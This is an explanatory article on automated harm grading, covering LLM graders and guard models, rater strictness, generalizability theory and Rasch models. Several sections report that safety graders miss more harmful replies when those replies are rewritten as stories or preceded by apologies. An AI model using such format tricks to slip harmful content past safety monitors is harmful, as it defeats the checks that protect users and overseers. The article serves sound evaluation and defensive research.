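# Rater severity and response-format bias in automated harmfulness grading

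## How automated graders score harm and how raters differ

In automated harmfulness grading, one language model classifies another model's reply to a request as harmful or not. AI developers and researchers use it when there are too many replies for people to read, as in safety benchmarks, red-teaming (deliberately attacking a model to find its weaknesses) and filters that check live conversations. The model that assigns the label is called a *grader* (also a judge, autograder or autorater). Its labels are used to calculate figures such as the *attack success rate*, the share of harmful requests for which the grader labels the tested model's reply as compliant.

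Two graders can read the same reply and disagree about whether it is harmful. Essay markers and gymnastics judges have the same trouble, and the statistical study of such rater effects is much older than language models. In that field, a *rater* is any person or machine that gives ratings. Two effects matter most for harm grading. Some graders are consistently stricter than others, and some respond to the form of a reply (its length, tone or layout) as well as to its content.

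### From a request to a score

Suppose a model is asked how to open a locked car without the key, and it replies with a line of apology followed by five numbered steps. To grade the reply, a researcher's software pastes it and the request into a *grading prompt*. *Simpler Is Better for Autograders* (Dev, Paskov and colleagues, 2026), a study from the research organization RAND, describes the usual parts of this prompt. An instruction and a scoring scale, with a description of each possible score, stay fixed for the whole benchmark, while the question and reply change each time. The prompt also sets the form in which the grader must answer. The grader then picks one of the answers that the *rating scale* allows, such as "harmful" or "not harmful", or a number from 1 to 5. The software repeats this for every request and counts the verdicts.

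Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, used an automated grader on HarmBench, a public set of 400 requests for harmful behavior. Six models each answered every request once. The grader, Claude Sonnet 4.6, labeled each response harmful or not harmful and gave a short rationale. The software could not parse about 4.6% of the grader's outputs, so Zhang excluded them. The harmful-response rate, usually the main result reported, is the share of harmful verdicts among the remaining outputs.

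Some benchmarks also combine verdicts on individual replies into a grade for the whole system. AILuminate, a safety benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, covers twelve hazard categories and converts a system's share of violating replies into a grade on a five-point scale from Poor to Excellent. Poor means more than three times as many violations as a reference system. Graders do not use this scale to score individual replies.

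Companies publish similar figures when they release a model. Anthropic's system card for Claude Fable 5.1 (2026) gives a harmless response rate of 94.67% on harmful requests, against 96.34% for the earlier Claude Opus 5, both without a system prompt. A gap of under two points is meaningful only if both models were graded the same way. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a "safe completion rate" and warns against comparing it with figures in older cards, because policies, graders and datasets change.

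### Kinds of grader

The simplest grader is a general-purpose chat model with a grading prompt and no special training. Zhang used one, and OpenAI's GPT-5 system card describes language-model graders that check replies against the company's policies.

A fine-tuned classifier learns its standard mostly from labeled examples. HarmBench includes one built on Meta's Llama 2 13B. Guard models are also classifiers, but their developers train them to separate safe from unsafe content in general, often as a filter in a running product. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) divides their work into prompt moderation, which checks the user's request, and response moderation, which checks the tested model's answer with the request as context. Only response moderation is harm grading in the sense used here. Widely used guard models include Llama Guard, WildGuard and ShieldGemma. Among newer ones, *TRACE* (2026)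 lists PolyGuard, which covers 17 languages and was trained on 1.91 million pairs of prompts and replies, and Alibaba's YuFeng-XGuard, which accepts user-defined risk categories.

The boundaries between types of grader have blurred. OpenAI's gpt-oss-safeguard is a guard model that classifies text under a policy supplied at the time of use, so anyone can change part of its standard by rewording the policy. Benchmarks also change the type of grader they use. Messing (2026) notes in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* that AILuminate began with a panel of several graders and has used a single evaluator trained by MLCommons since version 1.2. The choice of grader limits what a study can find out. A researcher can change the prompt of a prompted chat model while keeping the model, or change the model while keeping the prompt, but can't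 vary the standard and the model separately in a classifier that learned its standard in training.

### Strict and lenient raters

A strict rater calls content harmful more readily than other raters do, and a lenient rater does so less readily. Neither term implies a mistake. Anthropic describes the grading of responses to its single-turn harmful requests as "deliberately conservative." Under that grading, many replies that actively discouraged drug use still counted against the model because of the procedural detail in them. Whether this is too strict depends on what the company wants to catch.

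Rasch models, a family of statistical models that estimate each rater's position from the ratings themselves, give each rater a number called *severity*. The name suits school exams, where a severe examiner gives low marks, but on a scale where high ratings mean more harm, a rater who gives low ratings is lenient. *Rating the Raters* (Sachdeva and Boudol, 2026) fits such models to ratings of hate speech and states that raters with higher severity are less likely to label a comment hateful. Yet a caption in the same paper describes a model whose severity has gone up as a "stricter rater". From here on, *strict* always means quick to call content harmful, and *severity parameter* means only the number in a Rasch model, which is high for lenient raters on a harm scale.

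Raters also differ in ways that a comparison of averages can miss or mistake for strictness. One is inconsistency, as when a grader labels the car reply harmful on Monday and safe on Tuesday. Researchers often set a model's temperature, which controls random variation in its output, to zero, and repeated runs then tend to agree. Messing points out that this hides the model's uncertainty without removing it. In *Skewed Score*, a paper from the UK AI Security Institute, Dubois, Coppock and colleagues (2025) make a related criticism of the usual agreement statistics, which cannot distinguish random disagreement from consistent bias.

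Raters also differ in how much they avoid the ends of the scale, a bias called central tendency. A grader that never goes below 2 or above 4 on a five-point scale rates harmless replies too high and the most harmful ones too low, but its average can still look normal. This bias cannot occur on a yes-or-no scale, which has no middle scores.

Raters can also let one impression influence every rating, which psychologists call the halo effect. Sachdeva and Boudol's raters answered ten questions about each comment, ranging from disrespect and insult to violence and genocide. A rater prone to the halo effect might see one slur and give the comment higher scores on all ten. The rater's overall strictness would then depend on how many comments contained slurs.

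### Two kinds of error

If trusted labels exist, a grader's mistakes fall into two groups. The *false negative rate* is the share of harmful replies that it grades safe, and the *false positive rate* is the share of harmless replies that it grades harmful. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, measured both for several graders on 100 replies, half of them harmful by the majority vote of three people. Their rates convert into these counts:

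| Grader | Harmful replies: graded harmful | Harmful replies: graded safe | Harmless replies: graded harmful | Harmless replies: graded safe | All replies graded harmful |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HarmBench classifier | 44 | 6 | 11 | 39 | 55 |
| WildGuard | 49 | 1 | 6 | 44 | 55 |
| ShieldGemma | 25 | 25 | 5 | 45 | 30 |

ShieldGemma is the most lenient of the three graders and misses 25 of 50 harmful replies. The HarmBench classifier and WildGuard are equally strict overall, since each flags 55 replies, but the HarmBench classifier makes 17 mistakes and WildGuard makes 7. The number of replies a grader flags is therefore a poor measure of its accuracy.

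The total also depends on how many replies were harmful to begin with. If *p* is the true share of harmful replies, then

reported rate = *p* × (1 − false negative rate) + (1 − *p*) × false positive rate.

In the test set *p* was one half. Modern models refuse most harmful requests, so suppose *p* is 5% and, generously, that the error rates stay the same. The HarmBench classifier would then flag about 25% of replies and WildGuard 16%, so the two would no longer agree. ShieldGemma would come closest to the true rate, at 12%, but would still miss half of the harmful replies. When harm is rare, false positives make up most of the count, and even purely random mistakes raise the reported rate, because there are far more harmless replies to misclassify.

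### What can change a grade

When the same request gets different grades in two studies, the cause may be the reply's format, the grading prompt, the rating scale or the grader. Researchers confuse these causes, partly because they use "prompt" and "format" in several senses. Eiras and colleagues use "stylistic prompt formatting" for rewriting the tested model's *reply* as a bullet list, a news item or a story. Zhang uses "prompt wording" for the wording of the instructions to the grader. Messing warns that changing the output format, meaning the format of the grader's answer, may alter what a study measures. From here on, *response format* means only the surface form of the reply being graded.

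Confusing the effect of the grader with that of the grading prompt can reverse a conclusion, as in Zhang's data. In the main experiment, Claude Sonnet 4.6 applied 12 grading prompts with the same definition of harm, and one tested model's harmful-response rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5% depending on the prompt. A second experiment divided the prompts among three graders. GLM-5 gave the highest average rate, 14.2%, against 7.9% for Sonnet and 8.6% for MiniMax M2, but it had received all four prompts of the third wording, which had produced the highest rates in the main experiment. Sonnet's published rates for those four prompts average about 17%, so GLM-5 was somewhat more lenient than Sonnet on the same prompts, despite its higher average in the second experiment. Zhang warns that this experiment cannot cleanly separate the effects of grader and prompt.

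Even a well-designed study has to allow for the effects of grader and response format depending on each other. Suppose two graders read the same 100 harmful replies twice, first as lists and then rewritten as stories. Grader A flags 90 of the lists and 80 of the stories, and grader B flags 70 and 60. B is more lenient, flagging 20 fewer replies than A in both formats, and both graders flag 10 fewer stories than lists. These are *main effects*, which stay the same whatever the other condition is. Now suppose B flags only 30 of the stories. Switching from lists to stories still lowers A's count by 10, but it lowers B's by 40. When one effect depends on another condition in this way, it is called an *interaction*. The average drop of 25 is now wrong for both graders, and a fixed allowance for leniency can't correct B's grades, because B flags 20 fewer lists than A but 50 fewer stories.

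Whether an interaction exists can depend on the unit. In the first version of the example, the drop was 10 points for each grader, so there is no interaction in raw percentages. But A's odds fell from 9 to 4 and B's from about 2.3 to 1.5. A's odds fell proportionally more, so there is a small interaction in *logits*, the logarithms of odds. The large interaction in the second version is present in both units.

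When Eiras and colleagues rewrote replies as stories, three of four graders missed clearly more of the harmful ones, while the fourth, Llama Guard 3, missed about as many as before. *Skewed Score* shows how to include such differences between graders in a statistical model. A term for the grader alone captures its overall strictness, a term for grader and item together captures disagreement about particular replies, and a term for grader and tested model together can reveal whether a grader favors its own output.

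### When format is part of the harm

A grade that changes with a response's format often reflects bias. Adding an apology before instructions for stealing a car makes them no less useful to a thief, so a grader that then calls the response safe has made an error. Putting harmful content in fiction can make just as little difference. Anthropic's system card describes a request for a novel scene with a deceptive phone call about polling places. The model wrote the scene but left out the call script, on the grounds that it would work just as well outside the story.

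Numbered steps are a harder case because rewriting a rambling paragraph as five ordered steps keeps the facts the same but may make the instructions easier to follow. Zhang's grading prompts define harm as specific, actionable information that enables the behavior, and OpenAI scores replies in its multi-turn jailbreak tests by whether they could meaningfully facilitate a harmful request. Under either standard, the clearer version could deserve to be graded as more harmful. Length raises the same problem because the extra text may be only padding or may supply a missing step.

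When a rewritten reply gets a different grade, the change is a bias only if the harm stayed the same, and the grader being tested can't be used to establish that. Eiras and colleagues had people label the rewritten replies without seeing the old labels, and the two sets of labels agreed in at least 99% of cases. This is good evidence that the harm stayed the same, but a two-way label can stay at "harmful" even when the rewrite makes the reply much more or less useful to a criminal.

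The definition of harm matters as much as the labels. If the rubric covers only whether forbidden information appears in the reply, the paragraph and the five steps are equally harmful, and a grader that scores them differently is biased. The same grader may be right if the rubric is about how usable the information is.

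## Separating sources of variance with generalizability theory

Generalizability theory is a statistical method for estimating how much each condition of a measurement contributes to differences between scores. For harm grades, a researcher estimates how much of the variation comes from the replies' content and how much from the grader, the grading prompt and the response format. The researcher then predicts how much error would remain with more graders, prompts or formats.

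The founding text of generalizability theory is *The Dependability of Behavioral Measurements*, which Cronbach, Gleser, Nanda and Rajaratnam published in 1972. Brennan (2003), in *Coefficients and Indices in Generalizability Theory*, traces the theory's main ideas to technical reports from 1960 and 1961. Brennan's 2001 textbook gives a fuller modern account. The theory developed in educational testing, and researchers now apply it to language models too. For example, *Exploring LLM Autoscoring Reliability in Large-Scale Writing Assessments Using Generalizability Theory* (2025) covers human and language-model raters of writing in the AP Chinese exam.

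Before 1972, test researchers mostly used classical test theory, in which a score is a true value plus a single error term. Brennan's 1992 teaching module, *Generalizability Theory*, gives an example where this leads to a wrong prediction. Students write three essays each, the same two raters mark all of them, and the scores have a reliability of 0.74 on a scale from 0 to 1. The classical formula predicts 0.85 if the students write six essays, because it treats all error as if more essays would reduce it. The correct figure is 0.82, because some of the error comes from raters who favor particular students, and extra essays marked by the same two raters don't reduce that error.

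### The model

A researcher first decides what the grades are supposed to measure, which here is the harmfulness of a reply's *content*, the information it conveys regardless of layout. For example, the steps for opening a locked car are one content, whether they appear as a numbered list, a paragraph or a scene in a story. Grader, grading prompt and response format are the *facets*, conditions that could vary without changing what the researcher wants to know. The theory is best suited to a *fully crossed* design, in which every grader uses every prompt to grade every content in every format.

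In this design, each grade is a sum of effects:

grade = μ + *c* + *g* + *w* + *f* + *cg* + *cw* + *cf* + *gw* + *gf* + *wf* + *e*

Here μ is the average of all grades, and the single letters are the main effects of content, grader, prompt wording and format. Suppose the overall average is 2.4 on a scale from 1 to 5, and the car instructions average 3.6 across all graders, prompts and formats, so their content effect is +1.2. A strict grader with an average of 2.7 has a grader effect of +0.3. With no interaction, this grader would give the car instructions 3.9 on average. If its actual average for them is 3.5, the content × grader interaction *cg* is −0.4.

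The other pairs of letters work the same way. A grader that is lenient toward stories in general has a negative *gf* for stories. If all graders rate the car instructions as more harmful when the steps are numbered, the difference goes into *cf*. The residual *e* contains everything else, including interactions of three or more conditions and random changes from one run to the next.

The model defines the effects to be uncorrelated, so their variances add up to the total variance of the grades. Each of these variances is called a *variance component*. The effects don't have to follow a bell curve for this to hold.

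If each combination has only one grade, a researcher can't separate random variation from the higher-order interactions. Doing so requires repeated runs in which the model generates a new answer each time. Anand (2026), in *Ask Which, Not How Good*, graded everything three times and found that 99.8% of the repeats were at first exact copies of the first answer, because the software connecting to the models had stored it. If this had gone unnoticed, the graders would have seemed almost perfectly consistent.

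### Estimating the components

The usual method comes from analysis of variance. Leave prompts and formats aside for a moment, and suppose five graders each grade the same 100 replies once. The 100 reply averages differ because the replies differ in harm, but also because an average of only five grades is still noisy. A *mean square* is a scaled measure of how much a set of averages varies, and theory gives its expected value:

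- mean square for content = residual component + 5 × content component
- mean square for grader = residual component + 100 × grader component
- mean square for residual = residual component

The researcher substitutes the observed mean squares into the equations and solves for the components. If the mean squares are 4.32, 15.32 and 0.32, the content component is (4.32 − 0.32) / 5 = 0.80, the grader component is (15.32 − 0.32) / 100 = 0.15, and the residual is 0.32. The residual includes the content × grader interaction because no grader saw a reply twice. With four factors there are more equations, but the reasoning is the same. When a component is close to zero, its estimate can be negative, and researchers then usually report it as zero.

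These equations are simplest when no grades are missing, but grading runs usually have gaps. A *linear mixed model* handles gaps better. It has one term for each facet and each interaction, and the software finds the variances that best fit all the grades at once. Messing fits such models to language-model graders using restricted maximum likelihood, a standard technique for estimating variances. Stanford AIMS Lab's *Reliability*, a textbook chapter on AI evaluation, also describes a Bayesian version, which gives a range of plausible values for each component. The range is helpful when a study has few graders or prompts.

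### Ranking replies and applying a cut-off

How much of this variation counts as error depends on the purpose of the grades. Suppose a red team wants to find the ten most harmful replies out of 500. If the same graders grade all 500, a strict grader raises every reply's score by the same amount, so the order stays the same. The only terms that count as error are those that move some replies more than others, which are the interactions with content and the residual. Their sum is the *relative error variance*.

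Now suppose a benchmark counts every reply with a grade of 3 or more as harmful. A strict grader pushes borderline replies over that line, so the main effects of grader, prompt and format are errors as well, and so are the interactions among them. The *absolute error variance* is the sum of every component except content. Each kind of error has its own coefficient:

relative coefficient = content component / (content component + relative error variance)

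absolute coefficient = content component / (content component + absolute error variance)

Brennan calls the relative coefficient the generalizability coefficient and the absolute coefficient the index of dependability. Both run from 0 to 1, and the absolute coefficient is never higher than the relative one. An attack success rate depends on how many verdicts fall on one side of a threshold, so the absolute coefficient is usually the relevant one, especially for readers comparing figures from papers that used different graders.

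Differences in graders' strictness leave a ranking unaffected only if the same graders grade everything. If a researcher saves money by giving each reply to a different grader, those differences change the ranking. Rotating the graders, as *CyclicJudge* (Zhu, Tieleman and colleagues, 2026) does with a round-robin, can still make the differences cancel in a model's average score.

### Projecting the error of a new design

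A *G study* (for generalizability) estimates the variance components, and a *D study* (for decision) uses them to predict the error of a design that nobody has run yet. To make the prediction, the researcher divides each component by the number of conditions that the final score averages over. With three graders and two prompts, the grader component falls to a third and the grader × prompt component falls to a sixth, while the content component stays the same.

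Here is an invented example on a scale from 1 to 5. The format × prompt component is zero.

| Component | A single grade | Average over 3 graders and 2 prompts, 1 format | Counts as error in |
|---|---|---|---|
| Content | 0.80 | 0.800 | neither |
| Grader | 0.15 | 0.050 | absolute |
| Format | 0.03 | 0.030 | absolute |
| Prompt | 0.02 | 0.010 | absolute |
| Content × grader | 0.12 | 0.040 | both |
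| Content × format | 0.05 | 0.050 | both |
| Content × prompt | 0.02 | 0.010 | both |
| Grader × format | 0.06 | 0.020 | absolute |
| Grader × prompt | 0.05 | 0.008 | absolute |
| Residual | 0.20 | 0.033 | both |

For a single grade, the relative error variance is 0.12 + 0.05 + 0.02 + 0.20 = 0.39, and the relative coefficient is 0.80 / 1.19 = 0.67. The absolute error variance is 0.70, and the absolute coefficient is 0.80 / 1.50 = 0.53. A typical grade is therefore off by √0.70 = 0.84 points, which is a lot on a five-point scale. With three graders and two prompts, the coefficients rise to 0.86 and 0.76, and the typical error falls to half a point.

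That design uses six grades per reply. The same six could be spent in other ways:

| Design | Relative coefficient | Absolute coefficient |
|---|---|---|
| 1 grader, 6 prompts, 1 format | 0.79 | 0.64 |
| 3 graders, 2 prompts, 1 format | 0.86 | 0.76 |
| 3 graders, 1 prompt, 2 formats | 0.87 | 0.78 |
| 6 graders, 1 prompt, 1 format | 0.87 | 0.79 |
| Unlimited graders and prompts, 1 format | 0.94 | 0.91 |

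Most of the error here comes from the grader, so rewording the prompt six times for a single grader is a poor use of money. The choice of grader was also the largest source of error in Messing's safety data.

The last row of the table shows the highest absolute coefficient possible when each content appears in only one format, which is 0.80 / 0.88, or 0.91. Adding graders and prompts doesn't reduce the format component (0.03) or the content × format component (0.05). A second format would raise the limit to 0.95, but someone would have to rewrite every reply.

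Anand measured a ceiling of this kind in real data. The objects of measurement were whole AI systems, which is also the right choice for anyone who publishes an attack success rate, since that rate describes a model and not a single reply. The individual questions then become another facet. Anand had nine graders score 42 systems from 0 to 5 on general quality, not harm. With one grader, the relative coefficient can't exceed

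system component / (system component + system × grader component)

no matter how many questions the benchmark has. On MT-Bench, a set of conversational questions, the limit was 0.60. Adding questions is the usual response to a noisy benchmark, and beyond a certain point it has almost no effect on this kind of error.

The absolute coefficient does not depend on the cut-off, although decisions are easier when most replies are far from it. Brennan's 2003 paper describes a version, Φ(λ), that depends on the cut-off λ. It adds the squared distance between the average grade and the cut-off to the content component in both the numerator and the denominator. In the example, if grades average 2 and the cut-off is 3, the value for a single grade rises from 0.53 to 1.80 / 2.50 = 0.72.

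The value of 0.72 is not the share of correct decisions, as Zhu (2026) shows in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*. Zhu had Claude Haiku 4.5 mark short science answers against checklists of ten points, and constructed the answers so that the correct marks were known. At four different pass marks, 90% to 96% of the grader's pass-or-fail decisions were correct, while Φ(λ) was between 0.52 and 0.74. Even for the correct marks, Φ(λ) was only 0.54 to 0.68. Zhu's analysis treats the ten checklist points as a sample from a larger set, so variation from which points were sampled counts as error even when the marking is perfect.

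### Every content in every format

To estimate the format components, a researcher needs every content in every format. Two hundred contents in four formats make 800 texts, and grading each text with five graders and three prompts produces 12,000 grades. The rewriting takes much more work than the grading, because someone has to check that each version is as harmful as the original. If a rewrite accidentally drops a step from the car instructions, the lower grade it deserves goes into the content × format component and looks like sensitivity to format.

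Ordinary benchmark data don't have this structure, because each reply exists only in the format in which the tested model wrote it. Suppose a researcher scores such replies with several graders and prompts and leaves format out of the model. If the variance components are those of the invented example and formats are distributed at random over the replies, the estimated content component would be about 0.88. It would include the format and content × format components, so the researcher would be counting error due to format as real differences in harm. The grader × format component would merge with content × grader. The projected absolute coefficient would then approach 1 as the numbers of graders and prompts increase, although the true limit is 0.91.

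Comparing average scores for lists, paragraphs and stories doesn't separate the effect of format from that of content, because models tend to write procedures as lists and refusals as short paragraphs. Lists would get higher harmfulness scores even from a grader that ignored layout. In the theory's terms, content is *nested* in format. Brennan's module works through a parallel case, in which each essay question has its own set of raters, and shows that certain variance components then merge and no calculation can separate them.

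Format is also confounded with the model that wrote the reply. If one tested model writes mostly lists and another mostly prose, a grader that is lenient toward prose gives the same grades as one that is lenient toward the second model. A larger benchmark with the same two models would estimate the difference in grades more precisely, but it would not separate these two explanations.

Only part of the benchmark has to be crossed. Brennan recommends a crossed G study because researchers can use its variance components to project the error of almost any later design, including nested ones. Messing likewise advises running a small crossed pilot before the main evaluation. A researcher could rewrite 50 replies in four formats, estimate the format components, and use them to work out how much format error the ordinary benchmark contains, assuming the 50 replies are typical of the rest.

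### Fixed and random facets

So far, we have treated the graders, prompts and formats in the study as samples from much larger sets. The theory calls such facets *random*. A facet is *fixed* if its conditions in the study are the only ones of interest. Huebner, Skar and Huang (2025), in *Mixed Model Generalizability Theory*, describe a fixed facet as one whose conditions all appear in the study, and note that at least one facet must remain random. If every facet were fixed, every repetition of the measurement would use identical conditions, and the error would be zero by definition.

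When a researcher fixes a facet, its main effect drops out, and its interaction with content moves from the error to the quantity the researcher wants to measure. In Brennan's essay example, fixing the essay questions raises the relative coefficient from 0.74 to 0.88. In the harm example with three graders and two prompts, fixing the single format raises the relative coefficient from 0.86 to 0.91 and the absolute one from 0.76 to 0.83. The ceiling also disappears. These changes occur only because the researcher has given up any claim about how the same content would score in another format, not because the grades have improved.

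Researchers choose formats such as a bullet list, a news item and a story because they seem likely to matter, rather than sampling them at random, and it isn't obvious what larger set they represent. If a benchmark's users care about particular formats, treating format as a fixed facet and analyzing each format separately is more informative. Huebner and colleagues demonstrate this approach with eight scales for rating children's writing. For harm grading, it would give content and grader variance components for each format, plus the correlation between the contents' harm scores as lists and as stories. A correlation near 1 would mean that the graders rank the contents similarly in both formats.

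Graders are also chosen, and researchers disagree about how to treat them. Messing treats them as fixed, because evaluators select particular models on purpose and rarely want to generalize to a population of models. Messing still treats prompts as random, because a researcher could have worded the same instructions in many other ways. Zhu and colleagues also treat each grader's strictness as a fixed constant, measured relative to the average of a fixed panel. If the panel has five graders and a study uses three of them, the grader component is divided by three and then halved, because three graders already make up most of the panel. If the study uses all five, the component is zero. Any leniency the five share is part of the panel average, so it stays in the score.

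Anand treats graders as random but shows that the results depend heavily on which graders are eligible. The MT-Bench ceiling of 0.60 came from a set that included a deliberately weak grader and an outdated one. With only the six current models, the ceiling was 0.80. Anand also found that graders from different model families disagreed about twice as much as graders from the same family, so using a panel from a single company is likely to underestimate the grader variance component.

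Treating graders as a fixed facet is appropriate for a benchmark that always uses the same panel. It is a poor choice for comparing attack success rates across papers, because the grader changes from one paper to the next and that change is part of the error. For those comparisons, researchers should treat graders as a random facet and state which graders could have been used.

### Few levels, yes-or-no verdicts and rare harm

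Even in a study with thousands of replies, the precision of the estimated grader variance depends mainly on the number of graders. If grader effects are normally distributed, the standard error of a variance estimated from *k* graders is at least √(2 / (*k* − 1)) times the variance. This minimum is 100% of the variance with three graders, 50% with nine, and 25% with 33.

Zhu's simulations illustrate the problem for prompts. In each of 200 simulated studies, a grader scored 210 answers under three wordings of its instructions. The estimates of the prompt component were right on average, at 0.177, but their standard deviation was 0.183. The absolute coefficient ranged from 0.67 to 0.99 across the middle 90% of studies. Two teams studying the same grader could therefore disagree about whether wording hardly matters or makes the grades unreliable. The 0.91 in the invented example has the same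 weakness, since in a real study it would depend on a format component estimated from perhaps three or four formats.

Most harm graders label replies "safe" or "unsafe," and the linear model fits such verdicts less well than grades from 1 to 5. If a grader labels a reply harmful with probability *P*, the random variance of a single verdict is *P*(1 − *P*). This is 0.25 when *P* is 50% and about 0.05 when *P* is 5%, whereas the linear model assumes the same residual variance for all replies. The presence of an interaction can also depend on the unit, as with the lists and stories earlier. If one grader is stricter than another by one logit on every reply, the gap between them is 23 percentage points for a reply that the lenient one flags half the time, but under 2 points for a reply that it flags 1% of the time. A linear model would show this as a content × grader interaction, although the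 gap in logits is constant.

Stanford AIMS Lab's chapter instead adds up the effects in logits and treats the verdict as a random draw from the resulting probability. For ratings from 1 to 5, a similar model estimates the thresholds between neighboring scores, so the step from 1 to 2 doesn't have to equal the step from 4 to 5. Messing compared linear and logit versions on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam for language models. The largest component made up about 72% of the variance in one and 71% in the other, but the share for prompts rose from 2.7% to 6.1%. The language models got about 85% of the questions right. Harm verdicts are often more lopsided, so the two versions could differ more on them.

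In Messing's safety data, 94% of the 141 replies were safe, and nearly all the disagreement was about the other 6%, or about eight replies. A variance component averaged over all 141 describes neither the clear cases nor the borderline ones very well, and it could change a good deal if those eight replies were different.

Rare harm also lowers the coefficients, even when the graders don't change. Replies from a model that refuses almost everything hardly differ in harm. If the content component in the example were 0.10 instead of 0.80, with the other components unchanged, the relative coefficient for a single grade would drop from 0.67 to 0.20. Zhu found the same pattern with a related reliability statistic. For a simulated grader that was wrong 4.72% of the time, the statistic ranged from 0.01 to 0.68, depending only on how much the answers varied in quality. A coefficient from a red-teaming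 set full of harmful replies is therefore a poor guide to the same graders' reliability on everyday traffic. The error variances transfer more easily, so a study should report them next to the coefficients.

### Reliable grades can be wrong

All these calculations compare grades with each other and not with a correct answer, so a panel that graded purely by counting alarming words would be almost perfectly reliable. If every grader in a panel underrates instructions for fraud because they contain no violent words, the graders agree, and the mistake doesn't show up as grader variance or as an interaction. It goes into the content component, where it counts as a real difference between replies and can even raise both coefficients.

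In a crossed design, one kind of shared error is visible: if all the graders are too lenient with stories, the format component will be larger, provided the stories are as harmful as the other versions. But the size of the component doesn't show which format the graders judge correctly. They might be too lenient with stories or too strict with lists, and only trusted labels can show which.

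## Estimating each grader's strictness with many-facet Rasch models

A variance component describes a whole set of graders, but correcting one grader's verdicts requires knowing how lenient that grader is. A many-facet Rasch model estimates this. It gives each grader, grading prompt and response format its own value in logits, on the same scale as the harm of the replies.

### From two terms to many facets

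The Danish mathematician Georg Rasch published the original model in 1960. It has one term for the person taking a test and one for the test item:

ln(*P* / (1 − *P*)) = ability − difficulty

Here *P* is the probability that the person gets the item right. When ability equals difficulty, the odds are even and *P* is 0.5. Winsteps' *Brief Explanation of the theory behind Many-Facets Rasch Measurement (MFRM)*, written by John Michael Linacre, describes how the model grew from there. Andrich and Masters extended it to rating scales by modeling the choice between each rating and the one just below it. In 1989 Linacre added a term for the rater. In harm grading, the harm of the content takes the place of ability:

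ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *H* − *S* − *T*ₖ

*P*ₖ is the probability that the grader gives the rating *k*, and *P*ₖ₋₁ the probability of the next lower rating. Further facets enter as further terms. The Council of Europe's *Many-Facet Rasch Measurement* (2009), a chapter by the language-testing researcher Thomas Eckes, adds one term for an examinee's gender and another for the combination of rater and gender. If response format replaces gender, and the grading prompt gets a term too, the model becomes:

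ln(*P*ₖ / *P*ₖ₋₁) = *H* − *S* − *F* − *W* − *SF* − *T*ₖ

| Term | What it belongs to | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| *H* | the content's harm | higher harm ratings |
| *S* | the grader (its severity parameter) | lower harm ratings, so a more lenient grader |
| *F* | the response format | lower ratings for this format from graders in general |
| *W* | the wording of the grading prompt | lower ratings under this prompt |
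| *SF* | one grader with one format | lower ratings than *S* and *F* alone predict |
| *T*ₖ | the threshold between ratings *k* − 1 and *k* | a harder step up to rating *k* |

Every term except *H* has a minus sign, so a positive value for any of them lowers the rating. The generalizability model used the opposite sign convention, so a strict grader had a positive value.

A safe/unsafe scale has only one threshold, which researchers set to zero. Suppose a reply's content is at 0.5 logits, the grader's severity parameter is 0.4, and the prompt term is zero. The reply is in plain format, which is the reference, so the format term is also zero. If the right-hand side sums to *L*, the probability of an "unsafe" verdict is 1 / (1 + e^−*L*).

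| Case | *L* | Probability of "unsafe" |
|---|---|---|
| Plain format | 0.5 − 0.4 = 0.1 | 0.52 |
| Narrative format, with *F* = 0.6 | 0.1 − 0.6 = −0.5 | 0.38 |
| Narrative format, with a grader that is especially lenient toward it (*SF* = 0.8) | −0.5 − 0.8 = −1.3 | 0.21 |

Of 100 replies with this level of harm, the grader would flag about 52 if they were in plain format and 21 if they were stories. The same terms matter less for a very harmful reply at 4 logits of harm, where the probability of a flag falls only from 0.97 in plain format to 0.90 in a story.

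### Thresholds

A scale of safe, borderline and unsafe has two thresholds. "Safe" and "borderline" are equally likely at the lower threshold, and "borderline" and "unsafe" are equally likely at the upper one. If the thresholds are −1 and 1 and the other terms for a reply add up to 0.1, the probabilities are 0.19 for safe, 0.57 for borderline and 0.23 for unsafe.

If the thresholds are reversed, with the lower one at 1 and the upper one at −1, the probabilities become 0.38, 0.15 and 0.46. The thresholds are then *disordered*, and "borderline" is not the most likely rating at any level of harm. Graders may be using it only occasionally, or for some other purpose, such as replies they could not parse. The Council of Europe chapter treats disordered thresholds as a sign that a scale isn't working properly, although it notes that the mathematics doesn't require them to be in order. Some software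 forces them into order. Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment*, forced the order when they fitted the model to 17 language models' ratings of news summaries, so their analysis could not have revealed disordered thresholds.

A researcher can also give each grader its own thresholds. A grader that avoids the ends of a five-point scale would have a very low first threshold and a very high last one. Linacre, Wright and Lunz (1990) tried this with 15 examiners who rated 287 candidates for a laboratory certificate. Individual thresholds improved the model's fit but hardly changed the candidates' rank order, which correlated at 0.998 with the order from common thresholds. Individual thresholds also need more data, because each grader then has to meet a common rule of thumb of at least 10 ratings in each category. That is difficult for a grader that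 gives the top harm rating to one reply in a hundred.

### How the model separates strictness from harm

A grader that flags few replies may be lenient, or its replies may be harmless. With two graders and yes-or-no verdicts, it's easy to see how the model separates these explanations. Consider only the replies that exactly one of the graders flags. For any such reply, the odds that A flagged it and not B are

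e^(*H* − *S*ᴬ) / e^(*H* − *S*ᴮ) = e^(*S*ᴮ − *S*ᴬ)

The harm *H* has canceled out. If A alone flags 30 replies and B alone flags 10, the estimated difference in severity parameters is ln(30 / 10), or 1.1 logits, and B is the more lenient grader. If the model is correct, a set of mostly harmless replies and a mostly harmful set should both give an estimate near 1.1. The Council of Europe chapter describes this property, *measurement invariance*, as the main advantage of Rasch models over related ones.

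Replies that both graders flag, or both clear, contribute nothing to the estimated difference in strictness. This is a serious limitation in harm grading. Nearly all the disagreement in Messing's safety data was about eight replies. If two graders split eight disagreements five to three, the estimated difference is 0.5 logits with a standard error of about 0.7, so it is uncertain even which grader is stricter. If one grader flags everything the other flags and more, the estimate is infinite.

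The same happens to the harm estimates. If every grader calls a reply safe, the best-fitting value of *H* is minus infinity, and software usually sets such replies aside or reports an arbitrary low value. In the Council of Europe chapter's data, 18 examinees had only lowest or only highest marks. In a benchmark for a well-behaved model, most replies could have only safe grades. Adding borderline replies helps much more than adding replies that every grader calls safe.

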